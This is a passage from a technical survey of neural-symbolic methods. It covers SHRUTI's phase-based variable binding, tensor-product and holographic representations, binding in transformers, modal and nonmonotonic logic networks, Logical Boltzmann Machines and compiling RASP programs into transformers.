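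*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) compiles formulas into a network and uses training to choose among alternatives. A doubtful rule can be written as a choice between the rule and "true", with two weights that add up to 1. Choosing "true" has the same effect as leaving the rule out. In one experiment, the network was trained to pick out the correct rules from a set that also contained superfluous ones. The data were 1,024 truth assignments to ten propositions, so this test was still propositional.

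*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) starts from the source code of a game instead of logical clauses. Language models read the code and write the weights of a small network that plays the game without search or further calls to the language model. The games are private, so the models cannot recall a published solution. Hölldobler and Kalinke could prove that their translation was correct for every propositional program, whereas the correctness of these networks has to be tested on levels, renderings and starting positions that the models did not see.

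## Binding variables in a network: SHRUTI and tensor products

Grounding removes a rule's variables by copying the rule for every combination of objects. The alternative is to compile the rule once and have the network track which object each variable stands for as it runs. Researchers call this variable binding, and two very different methods for it appeared in 1990. *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (Shastri and Ajjanagadde, 1990) used the timing of the units' activity, in a system later known as SHRUTI. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) bound variables to objects by multiplying vectors.

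### Why a set of active units is not enough

Suppose a network has one unit for John, one for Mary and one for loving. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both activate all three, so anything that reads only these units cannot distinguish the two sentences.

One remedy is to give each combination of a role and a filler its own unit. A role is a place in a relation, such as the lover or the loved one, and its filler is the object in that place. "John loves Mary" then activates John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved, which are different units from those for "Mary loves John". But with 100,000 objects, every role needs 100,000 units. The remedy also fails when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Lisa" together activate the same four units as "John loves Lisa" and "Tom loves Mary".

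A poorly designed network that represents "John gave Mary Book1" and "Susan bought Car7" at the same time may also represent "Susan gave John Car7". Shastri and Ajjanagadde call this kind of confusion cross-talk.

They had another reason to look for a new approach: they wanted to explain how people make everyday inferences within a few hundred milliseconds. In their example, a reader of *Little Red Riding Hood* learns that the wolf heard some woodcutters nearby and decided to wait. The reader understands why at once, although the full explanation is that the girl would scream, and the woodcutters would hear her and hurt the wolf. Each step in this inference creates new bindings, which the network has only tens of milliseconds to form. That is too little time to grow new connections or change weights, so the bindings have to exist in the units' activity alone.

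### Binding by firing at the same moment

SHRUTI has one unit for each object and one for each role. An active unit fires a short pulse once per cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a pulse of 1 millisecond, which divides the cycle into ten time slots, or phases. Each active object's unit fires in its own phase, along with the units for every role that object fills.

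Consider two rules:

```
own(Y, Z)      :- give(X, Y, Z).
can-sell(Y, Z) :- own(Y, Z).
```

To compile the first rule, the designer connects the unit for the recipient of a gift to the unit for an owner, and the unit for the gift to the unit for a thing owned. The giver plays no part in the conclusion, so its unit gets no connection. The second rule works in the same way. When a role unit receives a pulse, it fires in the same phase one cycle later. "John gave Mary Book1" therefore spreads as follows:

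| Cycle | Firing with John | Firing with Mary | Firing with Book1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | giver | recipient | gift |
| 2 | giver | recipient, owner | gift, thing owned |
| 3 | giver | recipient, owner, seller | gift, thing owned, thing for sale |

In the second cycle, the owner unit fires together with Mary, which represents the conclusion that Mary owns the book. Twenty milliseconds after the start, the network has also derived that she can sell it. No connection links Mary to the owner unit. If Susan had received the book, the same connections would have carried Susan's phase.

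Grounding the first rule for 100,000 objects would produce 10¹⁵ ground instances. SHRUTI instead encodes the rule with two connections between roles and a few more between the relations. It can also apply all the rules at once, so inference time depends on the length of the chain, not the number of rules.

### Answering a question from stored facts

The table shows the network working forward from a new fact. It can also work backward from a question, in which case the connections run from the roles in a rule's conclusion to the roles in its conditions.

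Each stored fact has a unit that recognises a pattern in time. While a question about giving is open, a steady signal runs to the unit for each stored fact about giving. Whenever a role fires, it blocks this signal, unless the filler named in the fact fires at the same moment and cancels the block. The fact's unit becomes active only if the signal reaches it without interruption for a whole cycle, which happens when every role filled in the question has the filler named in the fact. Roles that the question leaves open never fire, so they never block the signal.

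Suppose the question is whether Mary can sell Book1. Mary and Book1 each get a phase. In the second cycle their phases reach the roles of owning, and in the third they reach the roles of giving and buying, because both giving and buying can establish ownership. The network holds three stored facts:

- "Mary owns Ball1" does not match, because the role for the thing owned fires while Ball1 is silent.
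- "John bought Car7" does not match, because neither John nor Car7 is firing.
- "John gave Mary Book1" matches, because the recipient fires with Mary, the gift fires with Book1 and the giver is silent.

The matching fact activates a separate set of units that carry the "yes" back along the same chain of rules. If no "yes" arrives within twice the time needed to cross the longest chain, the answer is "no". A "no" therefore means only that the network found no derivation.

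### What the timing scheme cannot represent

A cycle with ten slots has room for at most ten objects, and noise lowers this. The delay along each connection varies slightly, so phases drift as they pass from role to role. Shastri and Ajjanagadde consider a drift of up to 5% of a pulse per connection. Seven pulses, evenly spaced over a cycle ten pulses long, have gaps of about 0.4 of a pulse between them. Two neighbours can each drift by half of that before they overlap, which allows four connections in a row. For $n$ objects the same calculation gives

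$$\text{longest safe chain} = \frac{\frac{10}{n} - 1}{2 \times 0.05}.$$

Five objects allow a chain of ten rules, seven allow four, and nine allow only one. These are worst-case figures, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest replacing each unit with a group of units to make the timing more robust. The number of bindings has no comparable limit, since any number of roles can share an object's phase.

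Shastri and Ajjanagadde do not consider the limit a weakness, because psychologists estimate that people can also keep only about seven things in mind at once. But this agreement is weak evidence for their theory, since the number follows from their choice of 10 and 1 milliseconds. They cite recordings of synchronised firing in the visual cortex of cats, but say they are not claiming that the brain encodes rules this way.

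The basic system also cannot hold two temporary facts about the same relation at once. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Tom" were both active, the lover unit would fire with John and Mary, and the loved unit with Mary and Tom, so the pairing of each lover with the person loved would be lost. Giving each relation several copies of its units, perhaps three to five, solves this. Readers can test whether they have a similar limit by reading "Susan loves Tom, John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary, and Clara loves Tom" once and trying to recall who loves whom. *Multiple Instantiation of Predicates in a Connectionist Rule-Based Reasoner* develops this extension so that each relation can hold up to $k$ temporary facts, where the designer chooses $k$, and a rule that feeds back into itself can apply up to $k$ levels deep.

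The third limit is that, in backward reasoning, a variable that appears more than once in a rule's conditions must also appear in the conclusion, and the question must give it a value. The rule for McCarthy's butler's pantry breaks this limit because its variables for the kitchen and the dining room appear only in the conditions. If the question is whether room 3 is a pantry, room 3 gets a phase but the other two variables do not. The network could then check that room 3 adjoins some room and that some room is a kitchen, but not that these are the same room. It would accept any room with a neighbour, provided the building had a kitchen and a dining room somewhere. The system therefore has to exclude this rule and others like it, including transitivity rules such as "an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor".

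Forward reasoning can handle the pantry rule, because an extra unit can check whether two roles fire in the same phase. But all the relevant facts have to be active at once. Representing a room with five neighbours would take six phases and five copies of the adjoining relation.

No system can derive every valid conclusion in time proportional to the length of the derivation. Shastri and Ajjanagadde compare a system that could to a perpetual motion machine, and they chose instead to make a restricted set of inferences very fast.

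### Large simulations and later learning

*From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, the 1993 journal version, repeats the claim that such a network could hold millions of facts and rules and still draw inferences within a few hundred milliseconds. The claim is about a device whose units all work in parallel. To test how closely existing computers could approach such a device, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had by 1994 simulated SHRUTI with up to half a million rules and facts on two large parallel machines, the Connection Machine CM-2 and CM-5. Simple questions took between a few seconds and tens of seconds on the CM-2, whose processors all carry out the same instruction at the same time. The CM-5, whose processors can follow separate instructions, was much faster.

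These tests used random rules and facts, so they show that the design can run at this size but not that it reaches useful conclusions. Real common-sense rules may run into the limits on objects and copies more or less often than random ones do.

In 1990, SHRUTI had no method for learning. Shastri and Ajjanagadde did not solve the problem of turning temporary activity into permanent connections, though they argued that it was no harder than learning any other structured representation. Later versions gave the connections weights, which allowed for rules that usually but don't always hold, and used supervised learning to fit the weights to data. This is a limited form of the cycle's training step, since people still supply the relations and most of the structure. But each rule keeps its own connections, so its learned strength is easy to find without an extraction algorithm.

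### Binding by multiplication

In SHRUTI, each object and each role has its own unit. Smolensky wanted to represent both as patterns over many units, because he attributed much of the strength of neural networks to such distributed patterns. He also wanted to answer Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not properly represent structures such as sentences.

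His method represents a filler as a vector $f$ with $n$ elements and a role as a vector $r$ with $m$ elements. To bind them, it multiplies every element of one by every element of the other. This outer product, or tensor product, has $nm$ elements:

$$(f \otimes r)_{ij} = f_i\, r_j.$$

A whole structure is the sum of its bindings. Suppose John is (1, 0, 1), Mary is (0, 1, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Then "John loves Mary" is

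$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Mary loves John" has the same two columns in the opposite order, so the two sentences have different matrices. Without the roles, both sentences would be represented by the sum of the vectors for John and Mary, (1, 1, 2).

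To recover the lover, we take the inner product of each row with the lover's role vector, multiplying matching elements and adding the results. With the role (1, 0), this returns the first column, which is John. Recovery is exact here because the two roles are orthogonal, meaning their inner product is zero.

Now let the loved one's role be (0.6, 0.8) instead. It still has length 1, but its inner product with (1, 0) is 0.6. The sentence becomes

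$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\\1.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Probing it with (1, 0) returns (1, 0.6, 1.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. In general, each filler comes back multiplied by the inner product of its role and the probe.

A different probe removes the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the lover's role and 0 with the other, so it returns exactly (1, 0, 1), the vector for John. Such a probe exists whenever the roles are linearly independent, that is, when none is a weighted sum of the others. Penn, in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, associates orthogonal roles of length 1 with Hebbian learning and linearly independent roles with Widrow–Hoff learning, an error-correcting method. Exact recovery becomes more sensitive to noise when roles are similar. If the second role were about (0.99, 0.14), the corrected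 probe would be (1, −7.07), which could magnify any noise in the stored matrix about sevenfold.

Role vectors with $m$ elements allow at most $m$ linearly independent roles. With more than $m$ roles, some fillers interfere whatever probe one uses, but the errors grow gradually, a property Smolensky calls graceful saturation.

Many older encodings are special cases of tensor products. KBANN's promoter input, for example, has 57 positions, each holding one of four letters. If each position is a vector of 57 elements with a single 1, and each letter is a vector of four elements with a single 1, then summing the tensor products of each position with its letter gives KBANN's 228 inputs.

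SHRUTI's firing pattern is another special case of the tensor product representation, as Bruce Tesar and Smolensky pointed out in 1994. Each object's group of active units forms one vector, and its phase forms a second vector of ten time slots with a single 1. The complete firing pattern is the sum of the tensor products of each object's two vectors. SHRUTI's limit of ten objects follows because at most ten vectors with ten elements can be linearly independent.

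### Rules, nesting and a production system

A rule that moves fillers from one set of roles to another becomes a fixed matrix. Let $S$ be the matrix for "John gave Mary Book1", and suppose the roles are orthogonal and have length 1. To conclude that Mary owns the book, multiply $S$ by

$$M = r_{\text{recipient}}\, r_{\text{owner}}^{\top} + r_{\text{gift}}\, r_{\text{owned}}^{\top}.$$

The multiplication moves Mary from recipient to owner and Book1 from gift to thing owned, and it drops John. The same weights work for any filler, including one that the network has never represented. SHRUTI needs a new unit for each new object, but a tensor product network only needs a new vector. Rules that check whether two fillers are the same need more than one fixed matrix, because the check compares two parts of the input.

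Adding bindings together can still erase which fillers belong to the same fact. The sum for "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Lisa" is identical to the sum for "John loves Lisa" and "Tom loves Mary", the same problem as with the units at the start of this section. Keeping the facts separate requires a further binding for each one, for example to a vector that identifies it.

A sentence inside another sentence requires a further binding. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the whole inner sentence fills a role. If a filler has 100 elements and a role has 10, the inner sentence has 1,000 elements and its binding to the outer role has 10,000. After five levels of binding, the result has ten million elements. Parts at different depths also have different sizes, so the network cannot simply add them together.

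Charles Dolan and Smolensky used tensor products in 1989 to build a production system, a program that repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions match its working memory and changes the memory as the rule directs. They based it on DCPS, an earlier network by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton. Each item in memory was a group of three symbols, represented by a product of three vectors. Their network could run symbolic rules on distributed patterns, but only on a small scale. According to Shastri and Ajjanagadde, DCPS accepted only rules with a single variable, applied one rule at a time and was still prone to cross-talk.

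### Keeping the vectors the same size

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided the growth in size by using circular convolution instead of the outer product:

$$(x \circledast y)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} x_k\, y_{(j-k) \bmod n}.$$

For vectors with three elements, the outer product has nine products. Circular convolution adds these in groups of three, so the result has three elements again:

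$$\big(x_0y_0 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1,\;\; x_0y_1 + x_1y_0 + x_2y_2,\;\; x_0y_2 + x_1y_1 + x_2y_0\big).$$

A bound pair, a sentence, and a sentence about a sentence can all have the same size, and any of them can fill a role in a larger structure.

The grouping discards information, so recovery is only approximate. The network convolves the structure with a rearranged copy of the role vector and gets the filler plus noise. A separate clean-up memory then compares the result with every known item and returns the closest. With random vectors, the noise for a structure of three bindings has about 1.7 times the magnitude of the filler. Recovery still works if the vectors have many elements, because the noise points in no particular direction. With 1,000 elements, the result's inner product with the right filler is about 1, while its inner product with an unrelated item is typically about 0.06 above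 or below zero.

Nested structures are harder to take apart. To find out whom John loves in "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the network has to extract the inner sentence first, and the noise from that step carries over into the next. Cleaning up the extracted sentence would help only if the clean-up memory already contained "John loves Mary", which it does not when the sentence is new. Hitzler and colleagues report that the performance of such methods falls quickly as structures become deeper.

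### Is SHRUTI still propositional?

Shastri and Ajjanagadde present their system as a response to McCarthy's complaint, but Hitzler and colleagues still class it as propositional. A system with finitely many objects and no function symbols has finitely many ground instances, so a propositional program could in principle express all of its rules.

This is correct about what SHRUTI can express, but it leaves out the size of the network and the work of extending it. With 100,000 objects, adding one more would add about 30 billion instances to the propositional version of the gift rule. In SHRUTI, it adds one unit for the object, and all the existing rules apply to it immediately. SHRUTI therefore has part of the elaboration tolerance that McCarthy asked for.

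SHRUTI is weaker than the propositional network in other respects. A fully grounded network can classify pantries correctly, but SHRUTI's backward reasoner has to exclude the rule. The grounded network also avoids SHRUTI's limits of seven objects and a few facts per relation.

Function symbols would let SHRUTI represent objects outside a fixed set. Shastri and Ajjanagadde sketch a way to add them by giving an expression such as "the mother of Tom" an unused phase. The network has so few phases that it could represent only a handful of these objects at a time, so it still could not reason about all the natural numbers.

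### How trained transformers bind

Transformers have to bind variables too, but nobody compiles the method into them. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or part of a word in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, one position can read from the others. Each position $i$ offers a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the position that is reading supplies a query $q$. The result is

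$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q}}.$$

Replacing the exponential weight with the plain inner product $k_i \cdot q$ gives the recovery formula for tensor products, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The exponential reduces interference. In the example with roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the inner products were 1 and 0.6. If the query is ten times as long, the inner products are 10 and 6, and attention returns about 0.98 times John's vector plus 0.02 times Mary's. Attention also stores the pairs at separate positions instead of adding them into one matrix, so its memory grows with the length of the text.

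This formula shows what the architecture can do, but only experiments can show whether trained models use it this way. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts in which several people each live in a different place. They found that the models' vectors for a person and for that person's place both contained a component, which they call a binding ID, that marked the two as a pair. When they swapped these components between two people, the models' answers switched too.

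Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about characters who put drinks into containers. The model marked each character, object and state by its order in the story. It then brought the character and object marks together at the position of the state word, where later parts of the computation could look them up.

These marks resemble SHRUTI's phases in that both bind two things by giving them the same arbitrary label. But transformers store the label as part of a vector instead of as a moment in time, so there is no fixed cycle to divide up. The mark and the content also appear to combine largely by addition, while Smolensky's method multiplies them. Addition preserves the pairing because each word keeps its own position, but the pairing would be lost if the model summed everything into one vector.

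Labels based on order become less reliable as the number of pairs grows. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine language models on ten binding tasks, such as answering "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. In long lists, the positional label became blurred for pairs in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that used the paired word ("pie") and one that used a direct pointer to the answer. A model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the language models' answers with 95% agreement. The blurring resembles phases drifting into their neighbours in SHRUTI, but neither SHRUTI nor tensor products has a counterpart to this combination of mechanisms.

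Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on programs that assign each variable either a number or the value of another variable. Answering a question required following up to four assignments, much as SHRUTI follows a chain from giving to owning to selling. The transformer first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chain systematically. Wu and colleagues changed its internal activity and found that it used its vectors as an addressable memory, with particular attention heads moving values from one position to another.

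## Networks for modal, temporal and nonmonotonic logics

The systems described so far use rules about what is true or false in a single situation. Modal logic adds operators for what is necessarily or possibly true, and researchers also use it to represent what someone knows. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "at the next step". In a nonmonotonic logic, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Researchers have compiled all three into neural networks, usually with a proof that the network computes what the logic prescribes. They have run only a few small tests of learning.

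### One network for each possible world

Modal logic evaluates statements in a set of possible worlds, which can stand for different circumstances, moments or states of knowledge. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds count as possible from each world. "Necessarily A" is true in a world if A is true in every world accessible from it, and "possibly A" is true if A is true in at least one of them.

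d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*, build one CILP network for each world, a design they developed further in *Connectionist modal logic* (2007). Within a network, "necessarily A" and "possibly A" have their own units, like any other statement. Extra hidden units link the networks. If worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, there are four kinds of link:

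- "Necessarily A" in world 1 activates A in both other worlds.
- A in both other worlds activates "necessarily A" in world 1.
- A in either of them activates "possibly A" in world 1.
- "Possibly A" in world 1 activates A in one of them, which the algorithm picks arbitrarily in advance.

Their example has these rules:

```
world 1:  necessarily q :- r.
world 1:  r :- possibly s.
world 2:  s.
world 3:  possibly p :- q.
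```

The fact s in world 2 activates "possibly s" in world 1, which activates r and then "necessarily q". The links carry q to worlds 2 and 3, and in world 3 q activates "possibly p". But no world is accessible from world 3, so by the definition above nothing can be possible there. The example needs a fourth world in which p is true.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that the linked networks compute a modal version of the immediate-consequence operator. They also claim that, for a suitable class of programs, the networks reach the same final state from any starting point. The links can prevent this. Without the fact s, the example program derives nothing. But if the networks start with "necessarily q" true in world 1 and q true in the other two, the links keep all three true forever. This is the same circular support as in `A :- A`, and the condition on programs misses it because it examines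 only the written rules.

In *A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning*, Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2005) extended the method to intuitionistic logic, in which a statement holds only if a construction proves it.

d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, count modal and temporal networks among the evidence that neural networks have overcome the "propositional fixation" McCarthy complained about. This is doubtful, because relabelling each unit with its world turns the linked networks into one large propositional network, as d'Avila Garcez and colleagues themselves describe. Every statement still needs a separate unit in every world.

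### The muddy children

The main test problem is a puzzle about knowledge. Three children are playing, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. A caretaker announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks them all whether they know if they are muddy themselves.

If only child 1 is muddy, she sees two clean faces and answers "yes" in the first round. If children 1 and 2 are muddy, nobody can tell in that round. Child 1 then reasons that child 2 would have said "yes" if she had seen only clean faces. Child 2 must have seen another muddy child, and since child 3 is clean, the muddy child she saw must be child 1.

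Each child has a CILP network, and "child 1 knows that A" plays the role of "necessarily A". The network for child 1 contains four rules:

```
know-1-muddy :- at-least-1, know-2-clean, know-3-clean.
know-1-muddy :- at-least-2, know-2-clean.
know-1-muddy :- at-least-2, know-3-clean.
know-1-muddy :- at-least-3.
```

Links between the networks represent sight. If child 2 is clean, for example, her network activates "know-2-clean" in the networks of the other two.

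In this version, the user has to enter "at-least-2" or "at-least-3" when the round calls for it. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, in *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, add time by giving each child a separate network for each round, which makes nine networks. A new rule states that if no child knows the answer in round 1, child 1 knows in round 2 that at least two are muddy. Another rule does the same for round 3, and the other children have matching rules. The networks for child 1 then give these answers:

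| Round | Child 1 knows | Answer if only 1 and 2 are muddy | Answer if all three are muddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one is muddy | no | no |
| 2 | at least two are muddy | yes | no |
| 3 | at least three are muddy (if nobody said "yes" in round 2) | already known | yes |

The answers are correct, but the designers did the hardest part of the reasoning themselves. The puzzle is difficult because each child must work out what the others would have said in a different situation. The temporal rules contain only the conclusion that each further round of "no" answers raises the minimum number of muddy children by one.

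The number of rules also grows exponentially with the number of children $n$. Each child needs $2^{n-1}$ rules, one for each combination of clean faces that would let the child conclude it is muddy. Twenty children would need 524,288 rules each. M-of-N rules, such as "at least 5 are muddy and at least 15 of the others are clean", would reduce this to 20 each.

### What the networks learned

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained single networks to decide whether a child knows that she is muddy. They wired the links between networks by hand and kept them fixed. In each of two experiments they used 32 examples and eight-fold cross-validation, and compared networks that started with one compiled rule with networks that started with none:

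| Experiment | Compiled rule | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without time | the first of the four rules above | 84.37% (27 of 32) | 93.75% (30 of 32) |
| With time | "at least two are muddy" after a first round of "no" | 81.25% (26 of 32) | 87.5% (28 of 32) |

They conclude that the results confirm the importance of background knowledge. But the differences are only three and two examples, and different random starting weights could easily produce gaps that small.

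Most of the examples in the second experiment also could not occur in the puzzle. They covered all 32 combinations of five inputs, of which at most eight are possible. In some of the others, child 1 knows both that all three children are muddy and that child 2 is clean. If the correct answers follow the four rules, 23 of the 32 are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 72%.

These experiments tested compiling and training, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues left extracting the revised modal and temporal rules to future work. Borges, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2011), in *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks*, later used recurrent networks to learn descriptions of how a system should behave over time.

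Sulc (2025), in *Modal Logical Neural Networks*, makes the links between worlds trainable as well. Each statement has a lower and an upper bound on its truth in every world, and each link has a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. The lower bound for "necessarily A" is a smooth version of

$$\min_{\text{worlds}}\,(1 - a + L),$$

where $L$ is the lower bound for A in the world at the other end of the link. If $L$ is 0.2 in one world, a link of strength 1 pulls "necessarily A" down to 0.2, and a link of strength 0.5 pulls it down only to 0.7. A link of strength 0 has no effect.

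Training adjusts the link strengths to fit the data and to reduce contradictions, where a lower bound exceeds the upper bound. This lets the network learn, for example, which agents trust each other. However, weakening a link can remove a contradiction about "necessarily A" whether or not the two worlds are actually connected, so a set of links can be consistent but wrong.

### Withdrawing a conclusion with CILP

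Basic CILP is already nonmonotonic because it treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it cannot distinguish a statement known to be false from one about which nothing is known. Extended CILP gives each explicit negation its own name and unit, then compiles the program as usual.

This makes it possible to compile rules from default logic, which allows a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. "Birds normally fly, but penguins do not" becomes:

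```
flies    :- bird, not no-flies.
no-flies :- penguin.
```

If the network is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, it derives that Tweety flies. If it is also given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, "no-flies" becomes true and switches off "flies" in the next round.

"Flies" and "no-flies" are not opposites in the network unless a rule connects them. If the first rule were `flies :- bird`, both would be true of a penguin. To prevent this, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues give one rule priority by adding a negative connection from its hidden unit to the conclusion it should override. In CILP, false is −1, so this connection raises the sum for "flies" whenever the penguin rule is inactive. They compensate by raising the output unit's threshold, from 0 to 5 in their numerical example.

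They applied the extended system to diagnosing faults in a simplified model of a real power plant and compared it with standard backpropagation on three network architectures. They report that the results confirmed that background knowledge helps when the data are noisy. Their summary gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how large the benefit was.

### Conflicting rules as an energy function

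In a 1995 article, Gadi Pinkas described penalty logic, another approach to conflicting rules. Each formula has a penalty for violating it, and the preferred models are the assignments of true and false with the lowest total penalty. The total becomes the energy of a symmetric network, in which every connection has the same weight in both directions.

Suppose violating "if bird, then flies" costs 1, and violating "if penguin, then not flies" costs 2. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the energy is

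$$E = b\,(1-f) + 2\,p f,$$

where $b$, $p$ and $f$ stand for bird, penguin and flies. Four cases matter:

| Known facts | Flies? | Rule violated | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, not a penguin | yes | none | 0 |
| bird, not a penguin | no | birds fly | 1 |
| bird and penguin | yes | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| bird and penguin | no | birds fly | 1 |

For an ordinary bird, the energy is lowest, at 0, when "flies" is true, so the network concludes that the bird flies. For a penguin, the energy is lower when "flies" is false, so the network withdraws the conclusion. The "flies" unit has a connection of weight 1 to "bird" and one of weight −2 to "penguin". Its input is 1 for an ordinary bird, which switches it on, and −1 for a penguin, which switches it off.

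The network can also reason from conclusions to conditions, which CILP cannot do. Given that a bird flies, the energy is 0 if it is not a penguin and 2 if it is, so the network infers that it is not a penguin.

The penalties must be set from outside the logic, because it has no mechanism for detecting that the rule about penguins is more specific. If both penalties were 1, flying and not flying would incur the same penalty for a penguin, and the network would not favour either conclusion. Penalties also add up, so three rules with penalties of 1 that conflict with the penguin rule would together outweigh it. A CILP priority, in contrast, lets one rule override another outright.

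d'Avila Garcez and colleagues credit Pinkas with proving that every propositional formula has a quadratic energy function whose lowest states are exactly its models, and that it can be found efficiently. Reaching those states is harder. A network that only ever lowers its energy can get stuck where every single change would raise it, even though a better state exists elsewhere.

### Logical Boltzmann Machines

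Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, use a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). This is a symmetric network with one visible and one hidden layer, whose units switch on and off at random but favour states with low energy. The system, called LBM, first rewrites each formula as a list of alternatives of which at most one can hold. "If bird, then flies" becomes "bird and flies, or not bird". Each alternative gets a hidden unit $h$, which adds this term to the energy:

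$$-h\left(\sum_{\text{positive}} x \;-\; \sum_{\text{negated}} x \;-\; P + \epsilon\right).$$

Here $P$ is the number of positive conditions and $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. If the alternative holds, the bracket equals $\epsilon$, so switching the unit on lowers the energy by $\epsilon$. Otherwise the bracket is negative and the energy is lower with the unit off. With $\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the unit is KBANN's AND unit with a weight of 1, except that the network runs in both directions.

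A formula's weight multiplies its terms, so the lowest energy for any assignment is $-\epsilon$ times the total weight of the formulas it satisfies. For the two bird rules, the four rows of the table have energies −1.5, −1, −0.5 and −1, which gives the same preferences as before. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) presents the same translation and notes that the result is a standard RBM when there is no formula to compile.

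Tran and d'Avila Garcez argue that their translation is more direct than Pinkas's, which can require adding hidden units in several rounds. But for the formula "z is true exactly when one of x and y is", both methods use four hidden units.

One test of LBM's reasoning used formulas that require $M$ variables to be true along with at least one of $N$ others. With $M = 20$ and $N = 10$, LBM found all 1,023 solutions after about 7.5 million samples, or less than 0.75% of the roughly one billion possible assignments. A simple program could list these solutions with far less work by setting the first 20 variables to true and running through the combinations of the other ten. With $M = 30$, the share falls to 0.37%, but LBM needs about four billion samples to find the same number of solutions.

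For learning, they used the seven data sets on which França and colleagues had compared CILP++ with Aleph. They compiled 2.5% or 10% of the clauses in each data set, added 50 hidden units with random weights and trained the network on examples. A standard RBM with 100 hidden units received the same clauses only as training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Data set | RBM | LBM | Difference |
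|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 95.55 | 96.28 | +0.73 |
| KRK | 99.70 | 99.80 | +0.10 |
| UW-CSE | 89.14 | 89.43 | +0.29 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 79.13 | 78.25 | −0.88 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 62.93 | 66.82 | +3.89 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.54 | 71.84 | +3.30 |
| Alzheimer's: toxic | 82.71 | 84.95 | +2.24 |

LBM was more accurate than Aleph, CILP++ and the RBM on five of the seven data sets. Compiling the clauses accounts for only a small part of this improvement, since LBM was on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the RBM. Tran and d'Avila Garcez report no significance tests. The RBM alone was more accurate than CILP++ on six data sets, so most of the improvement over CILP++ probably came from the type of network and its training. As in the CILP++ experiments, the compiled clauses came from the data sets, so the results do not show how much LBM would gain from rules written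 by experts.

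## Programs compiled into transformers and recovered from them

Since 2021, researchers have also compiled short programs into transformers. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately.

### A programming language that matches the architecture

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to these layers. A variable in RASP is either a sequence as long as the input or a selector, a square table that marks pairs of positions. Two sequences are built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers its positions from 0. There are three basic operations:

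- Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every value, work at each position separately and correspond to feed-forward layers.
- `select` makes a selector by comparing every pair of positions and marking the pairs that meet a condition. This corresponds to the attention pattern, which determines the positions that each position reads from.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it, which corresponds to the output of attention.

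Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a program that sorts a list of different numbers. With its variables renamed, it reads:

```
is_smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank       = selector_width(is_smaller)
read_from  = select(rank, indices, ==)
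result     = aggregate(read_from, tokens)
```

(They print `<=` in the first line, but this would also count each number itself and move every result one place too far.) The idea is that a number's place in the sorted list equals the number of smaller numbers. For the input 30, 10, 20, the program works as follows:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller numbers in the list | 10, 20 | none | 10 |
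| `rank` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Position to read from (`read_from`) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Attention computes averages rather than counts, so the compiled transformer computes `selector_width` indirectly. Each position attends equally to the $w$ positions selected for it and to a marker at the start of the input. The marker has the value 1 and every other position has 0, so the average is $1/(w+1)$. This gives 1/3 for the number 30, 1 for 10 and 1/2 for 20, and a feed-forward layer converts these values into the counts 2, 0 and 1. A second attention layer then moves each number to its place.

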